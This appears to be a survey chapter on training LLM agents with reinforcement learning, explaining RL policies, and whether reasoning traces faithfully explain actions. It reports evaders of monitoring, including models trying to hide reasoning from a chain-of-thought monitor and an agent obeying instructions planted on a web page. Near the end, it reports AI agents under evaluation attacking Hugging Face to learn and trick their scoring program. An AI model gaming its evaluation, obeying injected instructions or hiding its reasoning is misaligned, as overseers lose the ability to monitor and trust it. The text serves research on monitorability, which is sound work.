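### Tokens, steps, turns and whole responses

So far "the action" has meant the command that the environment executes. For training, researchers can also treat a smaller or larger piece of text as the action, and this choice determines which pieces can receive different credit.

| Unit treated as the action | What shares one advantage | Main difficulty |
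| --- | --- | --- |
| Token | Nothing larger than a token | Someone must estimate the value of a half-finished sentence |
| Reasoning step | The tokens of one step | Each step needs its own score |
| Turn | The trace and action of one turn | False reasoning before a good action still gets full credit |
| Whole response or episode | Everything the model wrote | Good and bad decisions in the same run get equal credit |

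To illustrate why tokens matter, Wen and colleagues describe a household agent that must choose among three commands that differ only in their last word. The right one is "walk to kitchen". Updating the command as a whole raises the product of its token probabilities, but it does not control how much of the increase goes to "kitchen", the only word that distinguishes the options.

Treating every token as a separate action changes the problem if the usual discount applies at each token. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a reward that follows a 200-token trace is worth 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 of its full value at the first token. Later tokens then seem more valuable than earlier ones simply because they are closer to the reward, and this distortion grows with the length of the text.

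The method that Wen and colleagues propose, Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition (POAD), applies no discount within an action. The value before each token is set equal to the value after it, until the last token, where the reward and the discounted value of the next observation enter:

V(o, w₁…w_j) ← V(o, w₁…w_{j+1}) inside the action

V(o, w₁…w_j) ← R + γ · V(next o) at its last token

Training the model token by token provably has the same optimum as training on whole actions. It also makes the search smaller, because the model learns to choose one token at a time rather than one text among all possible texts.

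A common way to score reasoning steps is to sample continuations. In an example from Ke and colleagues, a program finishes the same partial solution five times, and three attempts reach the right answer, so the steps so far get 0.6. This number measures how often the text leads to success, so a false but helpful step can score well. People can instead label each step as correct or incorrect, which is expensive. Even then, a policy that accurately reports a mistaken inference would lose credit for the report.

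### Credit over many turns

These choices matter more in long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on assigning credit in language model training and cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails because of one bad tool call in its third turn, GRPO penalizes dozens of sensible later turns as much as the bad call.

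Dilkes and colleagues accepted this crude approach and assigned the whole episode's advantage to every token in every turn. On Frozen Lake, training raised their small model's average reward from −0.16 to 0.57. On Snake, results varied widely across the eight training runs, with a mean reward of −1.49 and a best of 0.45. They suggest that poor exploration was the main reason for the Snake results and that imprecise credit assignment also contributed.

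More recent methods assign credit in stages. *TRACE* (2026) divides a run at its tool calls, because each call changes the information available to the agent. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first sets an action's total credit and then divides it among the action's tokens, so an action doesn't gain credit merely by being longer.

*VETTA* (2026) gives an example from the text game ALFWorld, in which an agent goes to a desk, picks up a book and switches on a lamp. The three turns have advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. The method adds a correction to each token's advantage, and the corrections average zero over a response. In the second turn, "take" gets +0.180 and "from" gets −0.695, for totals of 2.528 and 1.653. Both totals are positive, so the update reinforces both tokens. It would usually also reinforce a false sentence in the reasoning trace of a successful turn, unless the sentence's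 tokens got very large negative corrections.

Better bookkeeping can't always assign credit correctly, because credit depends on what an action caused. Zhang proves that a text log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent might use tool 1 when a hidden server is up and tool 2 when it is down, and succeed every time. The log would contain only successes, so it wouldn't show what the other tool would have done in either case. To find out, someone would have to restore the same hidden state and try the other tool. The earlier example of policies A and B has the same problem, with words in place of tools.

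### Why training would produce reasoning at all

Thoughts earn no reward themselves and, as in ReAct, do not change the environment. It isn't obvious why reward would ever favor writing them.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study this with a thought Markov decision process (thought MDP), which adds a set of thought states and a set of thought actions to an ordinary MDP. At each step, the agent takes either a world action or a thought action. A world action may change the world state s and receive a reward, but it leaves the thought state τ unchanged. A thought action changes τ, leaves s unchanged and receives no reward. In a language model, the thought state is the text that the parser will ignore, and each ignored token is a thought action.

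Hanna and Corrado assume that a given thought action always leads to the same new thought state. They also assume that some positive reward is reachable from every state and that no reward is negative, since otherwise an agent could keep thinking just to postpone a penalty. Thoughts take time, so the discount γ < 1 applies to them as it does to world actions.

**An optimal policy takes no thought actions.** Let v*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from s without thought actions, which is positive because a reward is reachable. Suppose that an optimal policy takes k thought actions in s before its first world action, where k is at least 1. The number k is finite, because a policy that only took thought actions would earn nothing. If we delete all the thought actions and keep the world actions, the world changes exactly as before, and each reward arrives at least k steps sooner.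 The original policy was therefore worth at most γᵏ · v*(s), which is less than v*(s), so it was not optimal. With γ = 0.9, two thought actions reduce the value by at least 19%.

**Policy improvement selects a thought only if it leads to a thought state of higher value.** Policy iteration, the idealized procedure behind most reinforcement learning, first computes the value v(s, τ) of the current policy everywhere. In each state it then switches to the option that looks best if the old policy takes over afterwards. The two kinds of option have these values:

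- a world action: r + γ · E[v(s′, τ)], where s′ is the next world state
- a thought action: γ · v(s, τ′), where τ′ is the new thought state

Suppose the old policy took a world action in (s, τ), and the improvement step replaces it with a thought. The thought must look better than every world action, including the old one, whose value was v(s, τ). So

v(s, τ) < γ · v(s, τ′) < v(s, τ′)

The new thought state's value must exceed the old one's by enough to offset the discounting from the delay. With γ = 0.9, it must be over 11% higher.

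### The corridor

The two results combine in Hanna and Corrado's example, a corridor of ten positions with a goal at the right end. There are two thought states, τ₀ and τ₁. The initial policy always walks left, away from the goal, in τ₀ and always right in τ₁. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose an agent in τ₀ is five moves from the goal and earns a reward of 1 for entering it. The table compares its two sensible options, assuming a tie leaves the policy unchanged.

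| Improvement step | Value of moving right now | Value of switching to τ₁ first | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | Think |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Think (tie) |
| 5 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.59 | Move right |

At first, moving right is worthless because the old policy would immediately move the agent back. Switching to τ₁ takes one step but gives the agent a policy that already works. The agent also learns to move right without thinking, first at the positions nearest the goal and then one position further out with each improvement step. After four improvement steps, it walks straight to the goal from nearby positions but still thinks first when it starts further away, and after ten it no longer thinks at any position.

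Thinking was useful here because the initial policy already contained good behavior that a thought could trigger. If the policy had walked left in both thought states, switching between them would have gained nothing. Hanna and Corrado argue that language models meet this condition because pretraining on large amounts of text gives them many abilities that the right words can bring out.

To test this, the researchers asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the running totals written into the prompt. With the totals, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 5% to 96%, and Llama-2-7B's from 0% to 49%. This shows that good thought states are valuable to these models, but not that the models would find them, because the researchers supplied correct totals and left only the last addition to do.

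The proof that optimal policies never think also applies less to language models than it may seem to, because it assumes a policy can store the best action for every situation. A model that can't add five large numbers in one go can't do that. Hanna and Corrado themselves suggest that thinking may stay useful for agents with limited capacity. The proof also assumes that thinking lowers the return. GRPO as described above applies no discount per token, so an optimal policy could write thoughts or leave them out. Some developers add a separate penalty for length. For example, Dilkes and colleagues subtracted up to 0.5 from the reward as a response grew from 180 to 200 tokens.

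### Useful thoughts and faithful ones

In the thought MDP, policy improvement selects thoughts solely by v(s, τ′), the reward that the agent can expect after having a given thought. Whether the thought is true matters only if that improves the agent's actions. In many tasks it often does, because an agent that misreads a map, for example, tends to get lost. But if a false thought leads to better actions than a true one, policy improvement selects the false thought.

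In another experiment, Hanna and Corrado trained a small network to imitate an agent that wandered around a grid, emitting the symbol "A" before heading for the lower right corner and "B" before heading for the upper left. Then they rewarded the network for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It learned to emit "A", walk to the first corner, emit "B" and walk to the second, and it learned this much faster than a copy that could not emit the symbols. If the earlier training had paired the symbols with the opposite corners, the same reward would have favored emitting "B" first. The reward reinforced each symbol because of the behavior it triggered, regardless of what a reader might take the symbol to mean.

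The theorem supports part of the case for faithfulness. Improvement selects a thought only if the policy does better after it than before, so the thought must affect the action. Selection for useful thoughts therefore cannot produce policy B, whose words change nothing. But the theorem does not show why a thought helps. A trace about a locked door might help because the model uses the fact that the door is locked, because the word "locked" triggers a habit of fetching keys, or because the extra tokens give the model time to compute. All three would earn the same reward, but the model would act for the reason a reader takes from the trace only in the first case.

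## How these policies differ from conventional ones

A conventional policy and a language model can play the same game with the same commands, so they can be compared directly. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) compared them on 37 small grid-world games, each at four levels of difficulty. In one game, the agent stands in a room 11 squares wide with a gold key directly in front of it. To reach the goal, it has to use this key on a gold door, then find a red key for a red door. At each step it can move in one of four directions, interact with the object in front of it, or do nothing.

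### One puzzle, two policies

The conventional policy here is a neural network trained with PPO. Its input is an 84-by-84-pixel grayscale image of the room and the three images before it. One pass through the network gives a probability for each of the six commands.

The language model reads a description of the game and a drawing of the room in letters and symbols, with a legend in which K is a key and D is a door. In reasoning mode, it writes two to four sentences about its goal and its best move. It then ends its response with a line such as "ACTION: 1", which the parser reads as the command to move up.

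| | Conventional policy | Language model policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Four small gray images | A task description and a drawing of the room in text |
| Output | A probability for each command | Text from which a parser reads a command |
| Possible outputs | Six | Any text of up to 100 tokens, though only six commands count |
| Prior knowledge | None | Whatever it learned from text, including what keys do |
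| Computation per decision | One pass through a small network | One pass per token through a large network |
| Source of randomness | One draw among the commands | A draw at each token, including those of the trace |
| Memory | The last four images | Whatever the program puts in the prompt (here, only the current room) |
| Sensitivity to wording | None, though changes to the image can matter | The same room described differently can lead to a different action |
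| Training on the game | 2 million steps per game and level | None required |
| Main cost | About 4 hours of training per game on one graphics processor | About 5 cents per episode for GPT-5 mini |

The difference in prior knowledge is the easiest to underestimate. The language model already associates the word "key" with doors, but PPO has to learn by trial and error that one patch of gray pixels makes another passable. PPO also needed extra rewards along the way. After 500,000 steps with those rewards, it averaged 0.226 across the games, compared with 0.074 when the only reward came at the end. On this scale, 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is the score of a program written specially for the game.

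| Policy | Training on the games | Overall | Games with other agents | Games that test generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 2 million steps per game and level | 0.287 | 0.432 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning mode | None | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.437 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning mode | None | 0.228 | 0.134 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning, direct mode | 250,000 examples of good moves | 0.447 | 0.348 | 0.350 |

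GPT-5 mini roughly matched PPO overall without practicing any of the games, while PPO needed 148 separate networks, one for each game and level. PPO did better on the easiest levels, with a 61% success rate compared with 49% for GPT-5 mini. On the hardest levels, GPT-5 mini succeeded 19% of the time and PPO 10%.

The comparison is uneven. The language models read a labeled drawing, while PPO got a shrunken image without the colors that match keys to doors, though gold and red may still differ in brightness. Berseth also tested only budget models from the leading companies, so the scores don't measure what the best language models can do.

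When Berseth described each room in sentences instead of drawing it, Qwen3.5-4B's score in reasoning mode fell from 0.228 to 0.181, even though the game was the same.

Fine-tuning made the language model more like a conventional policy. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 in direct mode and 0.228 in reasoning mode. Berseth then trained it on 250,000 pairs of a drawing and a good move, with no reasoning in between. Afterwards it scored 0.447 when asked for the move alone and 0.444 when asked to reason first. On average, reasoning had stopped being functional. (Training on bare moves may also have taught the model to skip the reasoning even when the prompt asked for it.)

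### Saliency maps

A conventional policy produces no text, so researchers have developed other ways to explain it. One of the most common is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the input to show which parts influenced the output. A program can make one by blurring a small patch of the image, running the network again and measuring how much its output changes. Repeating this across the image gives every patch a score. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that does this for every group of five pixels to save computation. In the puzzle above, if blurring the gold key sharply lowers the probability of moving up, the key will be bright on the map.

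Each score comes from a real experiment on the network, but the experiment changes pixels, while people usually draw conclusions about objects and strategies. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such conclusions by changing the game. One of their games was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A famous strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. A trained agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the new tunnel was not bright in the same way, even if they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence of a general strategy.

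In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, for example by fixing it or by resetting it to zero every few steps. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, but the score's brightness varied over time in nearly the same way under all four. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how it affected the agent's behavior.

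Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They concluded that the maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their own experiments covered two games and one training algorithm, so they show that the usual inference can fail but not how often it does.

Later work has tried to make the maps more systematic. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts a study in which the bright areas for PPO agents moved closer to where people look as the agents improved. This makes the maps more plausible, but where people look is evidence about people's reasons, not the network's. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) identifies the underlying problem that nobody can check a heat map against the network's true reason without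 knowing that reason.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of simple questions that leads to an action, such as "Is the agent holding a key?" followed by "Is the door directly ahead?" To distill a policy into a tree, researchers run the policy, record its observations and actions, and train the tree to predict the actions. Small mistakes can lead the tree into situations the policy never encountered. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by running the tree, recording what the original policy would have done in each situation the tree reached, and retraining the tree on the enlarged data.

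The usual check is fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the tree and the policy choose the same action. A tree can have high fidelity and still explain nothing about the policy. For two Atari games, *ReShap* (2026) reports that the recorded play of one trained policy contained fewer than two distinct actions. A tree with no questions would agree with such a policy 100% of the time.

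Two policies can also choose the same actions for different reasons, like the two cars that drive identically although only one reacts to fallen trees. In the SILVER work, the tree scored higher in Ms. Pac-Man than the PPO policy it was meant to explain, so it was not a perfect copy. The researchers then asked people to work out the tree's actions from its rules, which tests how well people understand the tree, not the original policy.

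*STACHE* (2025) runs the policy itself, rather than a copy, in an exact search through possible states. This avoids any mismatch between copy and original, but it only works in environments with discrete states.

### Summaries of behavior

Another approach is to show people selected clips of the agent's behavior. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a standard method, picks short clips from many episodes. It favors moments when the choice of action strongly affects the expected return, and it avoids clips that are too similar. For the key puzzle, it would probably show the agent at a door rather than crossing an empty floor.

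Each clip is a true record, but the selection may be misleading, or viewers may draw the wrong conclusions from it. Researchers typically test a summary by asking viewers to predict the agent's next action or to pick out the agent from several others. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticizes this work for relying solely on user studies for evaluation. Such studies can show that people have learned to predict what the agent will do, but people can do this without knowing why it acts. For example, someone can predict that a car will stop at a red light without knowing whether it is reacting to the light or to the car ahead.

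### Language models as outside explainers

Researchers have also used language models to explain conventional policies in ordinary language. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distill the policy into a decision tree. To explain a particular action, a program follows the tree from its first question to that action and lists the conditions along the way in a language model's prompt. The language model then writes the explanation.

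They tested this on a simulated search and rescue with agents whose strategies they had programmed, so they knew the right answers. One strategy was to explore every room before clearing any rubble, and another was to clear rubble as soon as the agent found it. In some situations both strategies lead to the same move. For agents following the exploring strategy, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 such cases when given the conditions from the tree. It failed in all 20 when given only a record of states and actions, because it assumed that the agent's goal was to proceed with the rescue.

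In a study with 29 participants, these explanations helped people predict the agent's next move about as much as a human expert's explanations did. But participants could not reliably spot false statements, and some liked explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy because they would have fitted another agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made after the fact are not guaranteed to represent the actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, which is reasonable for predicting a robot's next move but less so for finding out why it failed.

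*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which summarizes a whole policy instead of explaining one action. A program turns the agent's observations and actions into captions, usually over 50 episodes, and a language model condenses the captions into a description. According to one summary, an agent with a narrow field of view followed the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle.

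Admoni and colleagues compared these summaries with ones that experts wrote after watching two-minute videos. On average, the summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84% of the summaries' points, counting partial matches as half. All the experts who assessed one agent rejected a claim that it frequently checked for walls in adjacent squares.

In a larger study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they matched a summary to the right agent. One participant praised the text for explaining why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. The language model had seen only captions of the agent's behavior, so it had inferred that explanation.

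Language models can also get basic reasoning wrong. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, asked seven models to explain the actions of PPO agents. In Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, an explanation scored 0 for soundness if it misstated an engine's effect or contradicted the agent's goal, and 2 if it was fully correct. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 and the smallest Llama model 0.48. More than a quarter of the large general-purpose models' explanations contained serious errors. The two models trained for reasoning, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, averaged 2.00 and 1.93, so frequent errors seem to be a weakness of particular models.

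Belouadah and colleagues also scored fidelity. They computed which inputs had most influenced the agent's action, listed them in the language model's prompt, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the top items. A perfect score therefore shows that the model used the list correctly, but not that the list captured the agent's reasons. The method that produced the list has much the same weaknesses as a saliency map.

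*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) allows more demanding checks by turning a textual explanation into rules that a program can execute. If the text implies that the agent brakes whenever its speed is high, the program can count how often the original policy did so. It can also let the rules control the agent and compare the results with those of the original policy. These checks would expose a false description of behavior but, like a decision tree, can't distinguish policies that act alike for different reasons.

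Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give the language model access to a driving simulator. To explain why a car slowed down, the model can remove another vehicle and see whether the car still slows, or see what happens if that vehicle turns. Access to the simulator raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five language models tested. Another language model judged the explanations, which is a weakness, but they at least draw on evidence about cause and effect.

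### Planning without writing

A conventional policy can do something between observation and action that could count as reasoning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found this in an agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The agent is a network that carries activations over from one move to the next and performs three rounds of computation per move. It has no built-in model of the game's rules and never writes text.

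Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board directly. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the activations first contained a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked.

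The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The plan in its activations became more accurate over those rounds. These pauses resemble the thought actions of the thought MDP because they changed the agent's internal state without moving the boxes.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues then tried steering the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's activations to represent the long route by adding directions taken from the probes. Steering produced the long route in 90–99% of cases for the agent's own path, depending on which layer they changed, and in 56–81% for a box's path. Random directions of similar size worked at most 34% and 32% of the time, respectively, so the plan in the activations helped to cause the moves.

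Most of this evidence comes from one network and one game, although Bush and colleagues report similar signs in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. The evidence is still enough to show that a policy can reason without writing anything. Language models have activations too, so a model may have planned without writing the plan down, whether its trace is blank or full.

### An explanation that can cause the action

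Suppose the PPO policy moves up in the key puzzle, and a language model then explains that the policy was going to fetch the gold key. The explanation may be true, and someone could test it by removing the key from the room. But the language model had to infer the policy's reasons from outside, and it produced the explanation too late to affect the move.

A language model that writes a reasoning trace before acting has that trace in its input when it chooses an action. Because the trace can be part of the process that produces the action, it can be faithful in a way that an outside explanation can't.

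A language model's reasoning trace can affect its action, but in any given case it may not have. GPT-4 explained the exploring agents' behavior by assuming they were doing what a sensible rescuer would do. A language model can use the same knowledge of sensible behavior when it writes a trace before its own move, and give a sensible reason for a move it would have made anyway. Its real plan may already be in its activations, as the Sokoban agent's was.

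## The case that the reasoning explains the action

The main argument that reasoning traces explain actions starts from the limit on how much planning a language model can do in its activations. If a decision takes more steps than the model can perform before it produces a token, some of those steps must pass through the text, where people can read them.

Many researchers treat traces as explanations without making this argument explicitly. In an earlier version of the survey by Barez and colleagues, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems presented traces as a way to interpret the model.

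### Why hard decisions need written steps

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, for the current token and all earlier ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel, but it adds no layers.

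*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) illustrates this for an agent with a small task. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Sometimes it receives a message that a background program has toggled a file's lock, but the message doesn't include the new state, so the agent must work that out from the history. For example, a file that starts locked and is toggled three times ends up unlocked.

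The result depends only on whether the number of toggles is odd or even, so a network does not need one step per toggle. It can combine toggles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which handles eight toggles in three rounds instead of eight.

Now suppose that some events depend on the state of other locks, as in this variation on the task:

| Event | alpha | beta | gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
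| Start | locked | unlocked | locked |
| 1. Toggle beta | locked | locked | locked |
| 2. If alpha and beta are both locked, toggle gamma | locked | locked | unlocked |
| 3. If beta and gamma are both locked, toggle alpha | locked | locked | unlocked |
| 4. If alpha and beta are both locked, toggle gamma | locked | locked | locked |

An agent that missed event 2 would treat gamma as still locked at event 3 and wrongly toggle alpha. With three files there are only eight possible states, so a network could still take a shortcut by working out what each pair of events does to all eight. A hundred files have about 10³⁰ possible states, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

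Suppose, as a simplification, that a model can apply one event per layer. With 40 layers, it could handle 40 events before acting, but not 100. If it writes out the state of the locks after each event, it needs to apply only one event at a time and can continue until it runs out of room for text.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The more tokens a transformer can write before answering, the more kinds of problem it can solve. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that transformers that write a polynomial number of steps (such as n² steps for an input of length n) can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

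The theorem concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters as its inputs grow longer, so it doesn't establish whether a particular trained model needed its trace for a particular action.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to measure how much a model can do without writing. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Summing four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

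In one of their examples, a tiny network has one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a number (depth 1) and applies a simple function (depth 1), for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), sums four products (2) and applies the function again (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and sums (2), for a depth of 3, which brings the network's total depth to 9.

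Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in a language model's circuit as interpretable, normally the tokens of the prompt and everything the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest serial computation between such points. The strict definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so they calculate an upper bound from a circuit they can write down.

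For the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models analyzed, the bound on sequential operations is 4370 + 8 · log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations, but each token the model writes allows up to about 4,490 more, so a 200-token trace allows nearly 900,000. The bound for the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662.

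The measure also shows how much the argument depends on the model's design. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations per token in each layer, and K the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from one token to the next | (L + T) · log D |
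| Transformer that feeds its activations back as "thoughts" instead of writing words | K · L · (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in these terms |

In the third design, every extra thought adds a full pass through the network that nobody can read. The case that the reasoning trace explains the action would be much weaker for such a model.

Current models still seem to be on the safer side of this divide. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that a closely related measure has grown slowly in openly available models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that none of the most capable internal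 models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a trace.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if some widely held conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve certain problems, including planning in a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. A model that must plan far ahead in an unfamiliar environment should therefore need to write out its reasoning.

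But these depths count arithmetic operations, and nobody knows how many a given piece of reasoning takes. A bound of 11,662 limits what the largest Gemma model can do silently, but choosing a lane or a web link may not come anywhere near the limit. Sheffield and colleagues' measure also ignores, by design, whether people can understand the trace. If ordinary reward training made a model's reasoning illegible, the model's score would stay the same.

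### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a trace might reveal how a model reached its action. The first, necessity, is that the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. The second, propensity, is that the model could do the task silently but tends to write its reasoning down anyway.

Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity has two parts. The first is that on a hard enough task, a transformer must use its trace as working memory, so the trace contains information that the action depends on. This doesn't show that people will understand the information, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. The second part is that the model learned to write by predicting human text during pretraining, so by default it uses words much as people do.

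A model's propensity to write down its reasons, even when it doesn't need to, can also be informative. Reward training usually scores the outcome, not the trace, so the model is under less pressure to make its reasoning look good than its answers. Korbak and colleagues report that models often openly state intentions that their developers would disapprove of. An agent that followed instructions planted on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An investigator would want this kind of reason, and the model probably didn't need to write it to make the transfer.

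The difference matters when a model has some incentive to hide its reasoning. A propensity to write out reasoning can disappear if, for example, training rewards shorter traces or the model learns that someone is reading. A need to write it out should be harder to get around, because a model that stops doing so will also fail at the task.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two studies from 2025, one by Emmons and colleagues and the other by Deng and colleagues at METR. Both used tasks that models could do well only with a reasoning trace, and found that the models struggled to succeed while keeping a monitor from finding what it was meant to detect in the trace.

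*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the result of Emmons and colleagues more strongly, saying that difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. "Force" overstates the result, because the models had difficulty hiding their reasoning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves expect that fine-tuning a model to hide it would eventually work.

Defenders of traces can also use necessity to answer some well-known contrary evidence. In several experiments, researchers slipped a hint into a question, and models used the hint without mentioning it. A commenter on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objects that using a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can easily do it before writing anything. The commenter has more hope for longer reasoning, such as working out how to do something harmful without getting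 caught. On this view, the experiments show that propensity is unreliable, which Korbak and colleagues already accept, but are not evidence against necessity.

### Incomplete traces as evidence

A more modest view, probably more common among people who study traces for safety, is that an incomplete trace can still give an observer some information about why the agent acted. METR put this view in the title of its 2025 study, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that a trace can be useful without representing the whole reasoning process.

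This view treats the trace as evidence about the action's cause. Take the car that moved over, either because of a fallen tree or because it was copying the vehicle ahead, and suppose an investigator initially thinks the two are equally likely. From earlier tests in which the cause was known, the investigator has learned that the model mentions a tree in 90% of cases where the tree was the cause and in 30% of cases where it was copying. If the trace mentions the tree, the probability that the tree was the cause rises from 50% to

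0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If the trace doesn't mention the tree, the probability falls to 12.5%. The trace was false in some of the earlier tests, but it is still informative. If the model had mentioned trees equally often in both cases, the investigator would have learned nothing from the same sentence.

A trace also has to add to what the observer already knows. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a trace with no information beyond the prompt can't help anyone monitor the agent. If a driving policy's trace listed every tree in view, it would describe the road accurately but wouldn't help explain the steering.

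This version is consistent with the finding that the prompt can affect an answer without going through the trace. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an influential early experiment as rejecting a naive picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. For a trace to be informative, what the model writes only has to vary with why it acts.

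The 90% and the 30% are hard to estimate. They have to come from cases where someone knows the real cause, and they may not hold in a new situation, especially one where the model has a reason to mislead.

### Inferring a motive from traces

Investigators had to rely on this kind of evidence after an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks took part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their full reasoning traces.

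One question was why the agents did it. They might have been looking for answers to their tasks or trying to find out how the program that scored them worked. Much the same actions could have served either purpose, so a list of actions would not have shown which one the agents had.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive the agents expressed. The systems tagged 97 agents as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, so the tags overlap too much to separate the two explanations. When the systems chose one main motive for each agent, it was the scoring program for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scoring.

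They acknowledged that this was uncertain, because they had no time to check the tags carefully and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The AI system they relied on most, GPT-5.6 Sol, made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A consistent bias in the tagging could reverse a split of 60 to 30, though random errors probably wouldn't.

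Other evidence supports this conclusion. By the day before the main attack, most of the messages the agents sent one another were about ways to trick the scoring program. A search of the traces found no sign that agents were manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scoring program. They seemed to assume that it would evaluate only their actions, not their reasoning, which gave them less incentive to write for an audience.

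Nobody tested the motive directly by telling similar agents how the scoring worked and seeing whether they still attacked. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their conclusion is therefore a reasonable inference about most of the agents' motives, but much weaker evidence about any single agent's.

### Actions that need no writing

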